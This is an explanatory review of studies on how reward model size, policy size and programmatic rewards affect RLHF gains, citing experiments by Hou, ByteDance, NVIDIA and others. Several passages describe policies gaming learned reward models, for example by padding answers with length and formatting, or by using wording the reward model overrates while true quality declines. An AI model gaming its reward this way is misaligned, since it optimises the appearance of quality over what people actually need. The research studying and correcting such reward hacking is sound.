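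This reversal led Hou and colleagues to suspect that larger reward models overfit noisy labels. When labelers disagree, some comparisons reflect little more than one person's choice. A large network has enough parameters to memorize those choices, while a small one may learn only the broad pattern. Correctness labels in mathematics leave less room for disagreement, which would explain why the larger reward model still helped on math problems.

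The guess that the 32-billion-parameter reward model learned noise is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. If the model had learned noise, it should also pick worse chat responses in best-of-n, but the study's best-of-n tests cover only mathematics, programming and science. Overoptimization is another possible explanation, because AlignBench scores dropped significantly with 16 responses per prompt, and more responses also made the proxy reward rise faster.

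Results from other papers are mixed. *RM-R1* (2025) lists InternLM2 and Skywork as families in which reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed those of 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, improved steadily from 7 to 32 billion. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the largest reward model produced the best results on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark, while the 7-billion one mostly made the policy's answers longer. The AlignBench reversal therefore probably doesn't hold for preferences in general, and may depend on the number of comparisons and how noisy they are.

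The larger reward model did not consistently improve MMLU scores. With PPO and the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the score fell from 71.4 before RLHF to 70.4 with 4 responses per prompt and 69.4 with 16, while the 9-billion-parameter reward model left it near 71. Hou and colleagues call this drop an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability as a side effect of training. With GRPO, the policy scored higher with the 32-billion reward model than with the 9-billion one at 4 responses (72.0 to 70.3), but lower at 16 (71.4 to 72.2). The team points out that MMLU depends mostly on what the policy learned in pretraining, so it is a poor test of a reward model.

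### Why training gained less than best-of-n

With the same reward model, best-of-n improved the average score on the four reasoning tasks much more than PPO did. This would normally suggest that the optimizer, rather than the reward model, limited PPO's gains.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO, though, because part of its shortfall is the difference between recognizing a solution and producing one. If a policy solves a problem in one attempt out of four, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 attempts, and a reward model that recognizes correct solutions will pick it. The PPO policy gets a single attempt and no help from the reward model. To do as well, it would have to learn from other problems how to solve this one on the first try.

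Poor fit may also hurt PPO more, since training gradually makes the policy's responses less like those the reward model learned from. As a partial check, Hou and colleagues had their reward models choose among responses from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model from a different developer. Larger reward models generally still chose better. Those responses were unfamiliar, but they had not been optimized to score well with the reward models, so the check can't rule out errors that appear only under optimization.

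Switching between PPO and GRPO changed the average score by at most 0.3 points in every setting, although GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and lengthened its responses more. Because both methods rely on the same basic idea, their agreement doesn't rule out the optimizer as a limit on the gains.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a similar shortfall at ByteDance, with policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. After RLHF, their policy's responses were only about as good as the best of five responses from the policy before RLHF.

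More exploration may recover some of the loss. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, sampled 64 responses per prompt, made the sampling more random, rewarded varied wording and loosened the KL constraint. Training a 14-billion-parameter policy with 64 responses per prompt raised its GPQA score by over 6 points, compared with about 3 points with 4 responses. This is a larger benefit from sampling than the 2024 study found, but *T1* started from a policy that had already learned to write long trial-and-error reasoning, which makes exploration much more useful.

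The team also found ways to improve the reward model without enlarging it. With a fixed number of labeled solutions, spreading them over more mathematics questions gave better best-of-n results than collecting more solutions to each question. On mathematics, at every reward model size, labels for each step of a solution worked better than labels for the final outcome. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to science and programming, so the team used outcome labels for all policy training.

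### The early plateau

To test whether longer training would help, Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts, enough for roughly 1,600 policy updates in a single pass at 128 prompts per update. The proxy reward rose throughout training, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

The published curve is not enough to test the capacity hypothesis, though this result appears to support it directly. Each point averages several runs, including runs with different reward model sizes and different numbers of responses per prompt. If runs with the 9-billion-parameter reward model stopped improving after 50,000 prompts, and runs with the 32-billion one after 100,000, the average would climb steeply to 50,000, half as steeply to 100,000, and then stay flat. That would look like an early plateau with marginal later gains, and readers couldn't tell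 that the larger reward model had doubled the useful length of training. Separate curves for the two reward model sizes would show whether gains last longer with the larger one.

The gap between reward and benchmark scores is also ambiguous. Some of the increase in reward may reflect real improvements in chat, which MATH and LiveCodeBench don't measure. Fast early gains are also common in reinforcement learning on language models. The Interconnects newsletter post *How to scale RL* describes runs that often make about 80% of their accuracy gain in the first few steps, so an early slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model has failed.

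At ByteDance, Shen and colleagues added 5 million new prompts to an original set of 1 million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked around step 3,500 and then gradually declined. To find the cause, the team examined the scores from their generative reward model, which compared each response with a reference answer on a scale where 0.5 meant equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that the reward model overrated.

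In the same run, scores kept improving on programming, where the reward came from running tests. (Shen and colleagues describe mathematics inconsistently, once as rising and then falling and once as improving steadily.) This contrast is better evidence for reward model error than the plateau in the 2024 study, because the policy and the optimizer were the same for both kinds of task. The policy's responses also became steadily less diverse, which the team treats as a second limit on RLHF. They improved the results without changing the reward model, by keeping only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores and starting with programming and mathematics. They didn't vary the reward model's size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have made fewer of these errors.

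### Smaller gains for larger policies

In the study's other main comparison, Hou and colleagues kept the reward model and training recipe fixed and enlarged the policy. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion policy. These figures are evidently percentage points, because the 9-billion policy's scores with PPO and 4 responses per prompt show almost the same gain on those benchmarks, 4.5 points.

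The gains from RLHF shrank as the policy grew, even when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, 22 times as many as the smallest policy and as many as the largest. If gains shrank only when the reward model was smaller than the policy, they should not have shrunk here. With the smaller reward model, the ratio of reward model size to policy size fell from 3.6 to 0.16, so a reward model too weak for the policy is a natural explanation for that decline.

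The ratio account could still hold if any fall in the ratio reduces the gain from RLHF, even a fall from 22 to 1. This version is harder to refute. It predicts equal gains at equal ratios, for example when a 32-billion-parameter policy and a 200-billion-parameter policy each train against a reward model of their own size. Hou and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, and a difference between the two gains would be hard to interpret anyway, because the larger policy starts from a higher score.

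Headroom could explain the decline under both reward models, as it could explain the smaller gain in the policy comparison by Gao and colleagues. The most obvious form of headroom is the distance to a perfect score. The 9-billion policy started at an average of 32.3 on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share only if it had started at about 71. That seems too high for a model of this kind in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6 on a 500-problem version of MATH and 53.6 on GPQA, according to the comparison that Hou and colleagues published with T1. Those two scores average 65, and including LiveCodeBench would probably lower the average, since the 9-billion policy scored lowest on that benchmark.

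However, distance to a perfect score is a crude measure of headroom, because RLHF mostly makes a policy more consistent at what it can already do some of the time. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a small policy always solves 20 and solves another 30 half the time, for an average score of 35. A large policy always solves 50 and solves another 10 half the time, for an average score of 55. If perfect feedback made both policies always solve the questions they now solve half the time, the small one would gain 15 points and the large one 5, even though the large one would still fail 40 questions. Best-of-n with a perfect judge would measure this headroom directly. Hou and colleagues report best-of-n only for policies of 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the effect of headroom on the larger policies is unknown.

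The shared training recipe also complicates the comparison, because settings that suit a 9-billion-parameter model may update a 200-billion-parameter model too little or too much. If the 200-billion policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps, as the larger policy of Gao and colleagues did, it may have gained less partly because it had changed less. The study doesn't report KL distance by policy size.

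A policy that gains less can still end up better. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, larger policies reached higher gold ratings against a fixed judge that gave only a verdict. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy again had the highest peak gold rating.

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites the 2022 and 2024 studies for the claim that larger models benefit less from "traditional RLHF", and contrasts them with newer work on reasoning. In the T1 experiments, which illustrate this contrast, Hou and colleagues raised scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 4.1 to 9.2 for a 9-billion-parameter policy, from 10.3 to 30.5 for a 14-billion one, and from 24.9 to 50.6 for a 32-billion one. The smallest policy was a GLM model and the other two were Qwen2.5 models, so only the comparison between 14 and 32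 billion isolates the effect of size. Between those two, the gain on AIME grew from 20 to 26 points. The gain on the easier MATH problems fell from 10.2 to 9.0, but the larger policy finished at 92.4 there and had little room to improve.

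## Do larger policies also gain less when the reward is computed by a program?

When a program computes the reward, there is no reward model that could be too small for the policy. If gains still level off, or shrink as the policy grows, reward model capacity cannot be the whole cause.

Performance levels off in published runs where a program computes the reward. Whether gains also shrink with policy size depends on the task and the measure of gain. On travel planning, larger policies gained more points than smaller ones. On mathematics, larger policies learned more efficiently, but this advantage flattened out above 32 billion parameters.

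### Travel planning at 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained policies of three sizes to plan trips. A hard request might be for a week in three Texas cities for two people on a $5,000 budget, with no flights and a room that allows smoking. The policy uses six tools to look up flights, distances, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary. Rule-based checks test whether the itinerary makes sense (real places, no repeated restaurants, somewhere to stay) and meets the user's constraints, and it succeeds only if it passes all of them.

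The team first fine-tuned each policy on 1,198 successful plans from a much larger model. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 requests with four versions of the reward:

- SUM adds up all the partial scores, so a plan that meets most of the rules earns something.
- MACRO gives one point for passing all the commonsense rules, one for meeting all the user's constraints, and a third for doing both.
- SUCCESS gives one point for a plan that passes everything and nothing otherwise.
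- CURRICULUM starts with SUM, moves to MACRO and ends with SUCCESS.

The table shows success rates on 1,000 test requests, with the gain from RL in brackets.

| Reward | 1.5B policy | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| SUM | 33.1 (+26.2) | 47.0 (+34.8) | 62.8 (+43.1) |
| MACRO | 30.1 (+23.2) | 48.2 (+36.0) | 58.9 (+39.2) |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 (+26.9) | 46.6 (+34.4) | 60.9 (+41.2) |
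| CURRICULUM | 34.9 (+28.0) | 49.9 (+37.7) | 57.0 (+37.3) |

The larger policies also learned faster and more smoothly. Gains grew with size in every comparison except the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters under CURRICULUM, where they stayed about the same. Hou and colleagues found the opposite with learned reward models, where larger policies gained less.

Points are a misleading unit here, though. Under SUM, the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) rose 6.7-fold for the 1.5-billion policy, 6.4-fold for the 3-billion one and 6.9-fold for the 7-billion one. By that measure all three improved about equally. The same change in odds is worth few points near either end of the scale, and the smallest policy started near the bottom. A policy that started at 80% would gain only about 16 points from a 6.7-fold rise. So gains in points can grow or shrink with policy size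 without any change in the reward or in how well the policy learns. (This doesn't fully explain the results of Hou and colleagues, whose 9-billion policy improved its odds about 1.2-fold. The same rise would still be worth about 4 points to a policy starting at 65%, and their 200-billion policy gained 1.9.)

The reward in this study also depends partly on a large language model. The policy writes its plan in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp converts the plan into structured data before the program applies its rules. DeepSeek only extracts what the plan contains and doesn't judge its quality, so it probably gives the policy much less to exploit than a preference model would.

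### What sets the ceiling and what sets the speed

Wu and colleagues trained for only about 155 updates. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran one policy for 7,400 and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours across the whole study. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted it with a saturating curve:

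R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A run with a small C_mid and a small A improves quickly but levels off at a low pass rate.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
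|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 8B model, longer responses | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 8B model, larger batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

With the standard settings, the fitted curve reaches 79% of the total gain at twice C_mid, 93% at four times and 99% at ten times. The policy has therefore nearly stopped improving after 10,000 GPU-hours, when it still fails almost 40% of problems. A learned reward model can't have caused this plateau, because a program computed the reward.

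Longer responses and larger batches raised the ceiling, but the policy needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. The loss function and numerical precision also affected the ceiling. Before the team settled on its final recipe, computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, as large a gain as many developers would hope for from a better reward. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or normalize advantages, mostly changed how quickly the policy approached the ceiling.

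This division doesn't always hold. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the final recipe, including the 32-bit arithmetic, the ceilings all stayed within about 0.02 of each other, so a setting that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may do little for a good one.

Scout, the larger model, reached a higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. But this doesn't show that a larger policy gains more from RL, because the gain is A − R₀ and a larger model usually also has a higher R₀. The two models also differ in more than size. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the 8-billion model uses all of them. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws across model sizes to future work.

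### Mathematics from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran the cleaner comparison of sizes. They trained seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They ran each configuration three times and tested the policies on 500 held-out problems. The failure rate L fell as a power of the resources X, which can be compute or data:

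log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The coefficient k is the learning efficiency of a policy with N parameters, and E(N) sets the overall level of its failure rate. Training on ten times as much data multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). Efficiency grows with policy size but approaches a limit, K_max: k is half of K_max at N = N₀, three quarters at 3N₀ and 90% at 9N₀. The gains in efficiency became small beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter policy was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because a smaller model completes more training steps.

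Higher efficiency doesn't guarantee larger gains in points. Suppose a small policy fails 80% of problems with k = 0.05, and a large one fails 45% with k = 0.07 (invented values). After a tenfold increase in data, the small policy fails 71.3% and the large one 38.3%. The large policy removed a larger share of its failures (15% against 11%) but gained fewer points (6.7 against 8.7). A benchmark table would show a smaller gain for the large policy, even though it learned more efficiently and the reward was always correct.

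The flattening is less certain than the fit suggests. Only one Qwen model is larger than 32 billion parameters. The same law fitted four Llama 3 models, but none has between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they can't show where the curve bends. All sizes used the same learning rate and batch size, which may not suit the largest. The training problems could also favor smaller policies, since Tan and colleagues ordered them by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them. When a 72-billion-parameter policy solves an easy problem on every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

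The two mathematics studies also disagree about whether a ceiling exists. In Tan and colleagues' law, the failure rate keeps falling toward zero, while Khatri and colleagues fit a finite ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) may reconcile them. Under simplified assumptions about how a policy shifts toward valid reasoning strategies, both kinds of curve closely approximate training over a limited range of compute. A good fit over such a range therefore can't show what happens beyond it. For example, when Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a free ceiling to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, but the actual curve leveled off near 65%.

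### Policy, prompts or optimizer?

If the reward is correct, the limit must come from somewhere else, and there is evidence for each of the remaining candidates.

The training prompts made the largest difference in the travel experiments. Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter policy on 1,000 requests, varying their difficulty but keeping the reward, algorithm and number of updates the same. The policy's success rate was 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, and 25.9% after training on hard requests alone. Successful plans were so rare on the hard requests that the policy had little to learn from. Doubling the number of mixed requests added less than a percentage point.

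The choice of optimizer mattered most for the smallest policy. Under the MACRO reward, replacing GRPO with ARPO, an algorithm that explores more, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 30.1% to 37.5%. ARPO slightly hurt the 3-billion policy, and under SUM it lowered the 7-billion policy's score from 62.8% to 58.3%. Larger policies therefore gained more partly because all of them were trained with GRPO. With ARPO, the smallest policy's gain under MACRO would be 30.6 points instead of 23.2, much closer to the next larger policy's gain of 36.0.

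Combining checkpoints from a finished run may give a better policy than any the optimizer found. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined the weights of two checkpoints from the same run. They kept the main part of RL's changes to the more accurate checkpoint and took the rest from the other, which wrote shorter responses. This raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 50.83%, the best of 19 checkpoints, to 54.17% without further training. That is only four more correct responses out of 120, which is weak evidence alone. But the merged policy also scored higher than both checkpoints on all nine mathematics benchmarks, beating the better one by 2.1 points on average, and a second run gave similar results. This suggests that part of the apparent ceiling came from the path the optimizer took.

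Training with a correct reward can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. After training with SUM, the 7-billion-parameter travel policy's average score on factual questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training made the larger policies worse at logic puzzles. A decline on general benchmarks after RLHF is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the reward model.

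The ceilings in these runs explain how quality can stall without a faulty reward model, but not why a proxy reward would keep rising after quality has stopped improving, as happened at ByteDance. When a program computes the reward, the reward and the measure of quality are nearly the same, so they level off together unless the policy memorizes its training problems.

The tasks also differ. Whether an itinerary fits the budget is a yes-or-no question, but an explanation can always be a little clearer, and nobody knows how much a policy can still improve on qualities like clarity. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against scaling laws that hold for arbitrary environments, which is a reason not to apply numbers from mathematics to chat.

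### The matched experiment

A better test would use both kinds of reward on the same task, one with answers that a program can check, such as competition mathematics. The policies should come from one series, say 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each policy would train once against the program and once against each of several reward models, from perhaps 1 to 70 billion parameters. The reward models would all learn from the same responses, labeled by the program. The program would also score every trained policy on held-out problems, serving as an almost perfect gold reward.

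The number to compare is a policy's gain with a reward model divided by its gain with the program, which is the share of the available gain that the reward model delivers. The table gives invented gains, in points, for two policies.

| Reward | 7B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 10 | 4 |
| 7B reward model, if the larger policy only has less headroom | 8 (80%) | 3.2 (80%) |
| 7B reward model, if it is also too weak for the larger policy | 8 (80%) | 1.2 (30%) |

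The gain falls with policy size in both cases, so the first row is needed to tell them apart. Adding a 70-billion-parameter reward model would help separate the effect of the size ratio from that of absolute size. If only the ratio matters, the 70-billion-parameter policy should get the same 80% with this reward model as the 7-billion-parameter policy gets with the 7-billion-parameter one.

Several details could spoil the comparison. A reward model gives graded scores, while a simple program gives 0 or 1, so a policy might learn more from a reward model when every attempt is wrong. Converting the reward model's scores to 0 or 1 in some runs would control for this. The reward models should be trained on responses from policies of every size, or a poor fit to some policies' responses will look like a lack of capacity. The learning rate should also be tuned separately for each policy size.

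Each combination also needs several runs. In three identical runs by Khatri and colleagues, the ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points in either direction, about as much as Hou and colleagues gained from a larger reward model. The damage from a weak learned reward can be just as small. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choosing checkpoints by the weak verifier's reward meant choosing the last ones, whose reward from the reference panel was between 0.45% and 1.81% lower than the best checkpoint's.

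No published study seems to have run this experiment in full. Tan and colleagues trained policies across a wide range of sizes with a reward computed by a program. Raychev and colleagues covered much of the learned-reward half, with 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judging method, but they didn't repeat runs with different random seeds, and their task was writing stories, whose quality no program can check. Hou and colleagues came close on mathematics, using reward models trained on correctness labels. To complete the experiment, they would also have needed to train each policy size with correctness itself as the reward.

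## Does a reward model several times larger than the policy still help?

A reward model several times larger than the policy still helps, but how much depends on what the experimenter measures. In an experiment published in December 2025, NVIDIA trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the largest reward model gave the best chat answers after controlling for length and formatting. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models for a 13-billion-parameter policy, and found that the larger one brought a clear gain in mathematics and marginal gains elsewhere.

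### NVIDIA's four reward models

The experiment is part of *Nemotron-Cascade*, a recipe for training small reasoning models. The team trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Just over half of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two open datasets of human ratings. To make more pairs, the team had a strong language model answer a slightly off-topic version of a prompt and a weaker model answer the real one. The stronger model's answer is labeled as rejected, so a reward model can't get these pairs right just by picking the more polished answer.

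The team first tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 96.65 | 85.09 | 90.54 | 95.64 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 96.93 | 87.72 | 91.62 | 96.63 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 96.37 | 89.04 | 91.76 | 97.09 |
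| 72B | 95.15 | 98.60 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |

The error rate fell from 8.0% to 4.9%, or by about 40%, as the reward model grew tenfold. The gains were uneven, with only a third of a point between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The choice of pretrained model mattered about as much as a doubling in size. The best reward model built on the newer Qwen3-14B scored 91.72, slightly below the older 7-billion-parameter model.

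Each reward model was then used to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, an earlier NVIDIA model specialized in mathematics and programming. The reward models were therefore about 1, 2, 4.6 and 10 times the size of the policy. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward models scored only the policy's final answer, without access to the reasoning before it.

The team took the training prompts from the reward models' own preference data, because prompts unlike those often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The smaller reward models therefore did not have to score answers to unfamiliar prompts, which is the hardest case. The team also removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts, which a program can grade more reliably. Removing them makes the experiment a fairly pure test of preference RLHF, unlike the 2024 comparison of 9- and 32-billion-parameter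 reward models by Hou and colleagues.

### What style control measures

The main test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in NVIDIA's evaluations) compares the policy's answer to each request with a baseline model's. Like people, such judges tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, so a policy can win more comparisons by writing more, even if the substance stays the same.

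Style control is a statistical correction for this. The Chatbot Arena website, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, uses it for its rankings. Ordinary rankings fit a strength s to every model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Style control adds a term for the differences in style between the two answers:

log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ · z

Here z is the measured differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and γ is how much each difference sways the judge. The fit estimates the strengths and γ together, and the adjusted score uses only the strengths. Suppose a policy beats the baseline in 55% of comparisons, which is a log odds of 0.2. If its longer answers account for 0.3 of that, the adjusted log odds is −0.1, so without the advantage from length the policy would win 47.5% of comparisons.

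Style control can't correct for a confident tone or flattery, because z doesn't include them. It may also subtract part of a real improvement when an answer is longer because it covers more of what the user needs.

Under style control, the policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the highest ArenaHard score of the four. The policy trained with the 7-billion one scored substantially higher without style control than with it, which suggests that much of its apparent gain came from style. The training curves are consistent with this. With the 7-billion reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer and longer outputs, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion one.

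### Why a small reward model rewards length

The explanation in *Nemotron-Cascade* is that smaller reward models respond more to an answer's style than to its overall quality. This is the length shortcut that Gao and colleagues imagined.

A simple model shows why the problem can appear late in training. Suppose the reward model's score is Q + bL, where Q is the quality of a response, L is its length and b is the bonus the reward model gives for length. If quality and length vary independently among the responses to one prompt, the share of the variation in scores that comes from length is

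b²Var(L) / (Var(Q) + b²Var(L))

Early in training, the policy's answers differ a lot in quality. With invented values of 1 for Var(Q) and 0.1 for b²Var(L), length accounts for 9% of the variation in scores. Later the answers are more uniformly good, and Var(Q) might fall to 0.1, in which case length accounts for half. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the updates stay as large, but half of the variation behind them now comes from length. If a larger reward model halved the bonus b, length's share would be 2% early and 20% late. On this account, a larger reward model delays and weakens length exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

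This bonus also depends on how the reward model is trained. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter reward models by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. One reward model had learned only from which response people preferred, and the other had also learned from their written feedback. The policy trained with the second gave shorter responses and did better on a later version of ArenaHard, by 12.92% on average across four judges.

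Developers can also correct the score directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, pairs an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a penalty proportional to response length. In the simple model above, a penalty of b per unit of length would cancel the bonus. Real reward models probably don't give the same bonus on every prompt, so a single penalty will be too weak for some responses and will make others too short.

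The NVIDIA team also makes the broader claim that larger reward models handle responses unlike their training data better. This fits how Gao and colleagues interpreted their scaling law, but the evidence in *Nemotron-Cascade* is indirect. Training was steadier and final scores were better with larger reward models, but a smaller length bonus alone could explain both. A direct test would be to have people, or a much stronger model, rank responses from late in training and then measure how often each reward model agrees with those rankings.

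### When the gains stopped

The smaller reward model also made training less stable. In early runs with the 7-billion reward model, training stayed stable for only about 350 steps. Three changes to the training procedure extended this to 950:

- The team added a KL penalty.
- A sequence-level loss gave every response equal weight. Under the usual token-level loss, a 900-word answer counts nine times as much as a 100-word one, which can speed up growth in length.
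- Reward shaping squeezed extreme scores with the tanh function. A response three standard deviations above its group's mean then has 1.3 times the reward of a response one standard deviation above it, instead of three times.

The table gives scores for the best checkpoint before collapse in each setting. Two of the runs used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to train a different and much stronger policy with 8 billion parameters.

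| Reward model | Settings | Best step | ArenaHard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| 7B | The same, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |
| 72B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 500 | 90.03 | 89.11 | 73.80 |
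| 72B | No KL penalty, token-level loss | 600 | 91.04 | 89.37 | 75.03 |

The 72-billion reward model needed none of the three changes, and the policy did slightly better without them.

The second and third rows are the most informative about the limits of a small reward model. With reward shaping, training lasted 400 steps longer and the ordinary ArenaHard score rose by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and the AIME score by 2.0. If this pattern is real, the extra steps mainly improved style, and better stability let the policy keep training after it had stopped learning anything useful. But the runs used different settings, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

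Style control lowers the policy's odds of winning by about the same proportion with both reward models, 8% to 18% with the 7-billion-parameter one and 9% to 17% with the 72-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the drop is 2.1 to 5.0 with the smaller model and only 0.9 to 1.7 with the larger one, but when a policy already wins 90% of its comparisons, its win rate changes by few points for a given change in odds. Odds are the fairer unit because style control works on log odds. So the evidence that the larger reward model curbs style exploitation has to come from the four runs with a common policy, and from their length curves.

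Those four runs all used the recipe that suits the 72-billion-parameter reward model, without the protections that the smallest one, at 7 billion, needs. Some of the smallest model's disadvantage may therefore be instability that a developer could have fixed with little effort. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports only one run for each reward model, though it acknowledges that RLHF adds variance.

### The gain in mathematics

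The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter model. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the score by less than one point.

Three points on AIME is about one problem out of 30. NVIDIA averages AIME scores over 64 attempts per problem, so random variation in the answers can't easily explain the difference, but random variation in training might. In the table, the three settings that use the same 7-billion-parameter reward model differ by 2 points on AIME.

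It's also odd that a reward model should improve mathematics at all when it scores no mathematics during training. The team explains such improvements by suggesting that RLHF makes the policy less repetitive and verbose, so that it reasons more efficiently. Training with a reward model that favors long answers would presumably reduce this benefit. But when the team trained their final 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, its programming score (LiveCodeBench) rose by 10.6 points and its mathematics score (AIME 2025) by only 3.5. If brevity caused these gains, the choice of reward model should have affected programming at least as much as mathematics.

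The 72-billion-parameter reward model still made some errors, even though it was nine times the policy's size. The same RLHF stage lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on IFEval from 66.3 to 45.5. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. NVIDIA attributes the drop partly to the reward model encouraging qualities people like at the expense of strict constraints. NVIDIA repaired the damage with a later training stage in which a program checked whether responses followed the instructions.

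### A 70-billion reward model for a 13-billion policy

Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts to find out which matter most in preference training. To compare reward models, they used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger reward model was 5.4 times the size of the policy.

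The team's main preference dataset was UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings of responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They also trained reward models on a larger mixture of datasets.

In direct tests, the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored higher on RewardBench than the 13-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback data, and it picked better responses in best-of-16. Most of this advantage disappeared after PPO training. Mathematics scores rose by up to 5%, but the improvements in other categories were marginal, which surprised the team. Better preference data helped more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Using PPO instead of DPO improved scores by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

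Best-of-n improved clearly, but the trained policy improved much less, so the optimizer or a poor fit between the reward model and the policy may have limited the policy's gains. However, best-of-n had the advantage of extra attempts, as in the study by Hou and colleagues.

The comparison was also not perfectly controlled. Ivison and colleagues used a lower KL penalty with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which tolerated it better. This was sensible tuning, and that tolerance is a benefit of the larger reward model, but the small improvement reflects changes in both reward model size and KL penalty. Different benchmarks also peaked at different points in training, so some scores are below their peak at any single checkpoint.

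### Why the two results differ

The two teams measured different things. NVIDIA's clearest result comes from a chat benchmark that corrects for style, so a reward model that encourages padding does badly on it. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter reward model would have looked better, and the 72-billion one would have had a smaller advantage. Ivison and colleagues tested factual knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Scores on several of these depend heavily on what the policy learned in pretraining, so no reward model could have changed them much.

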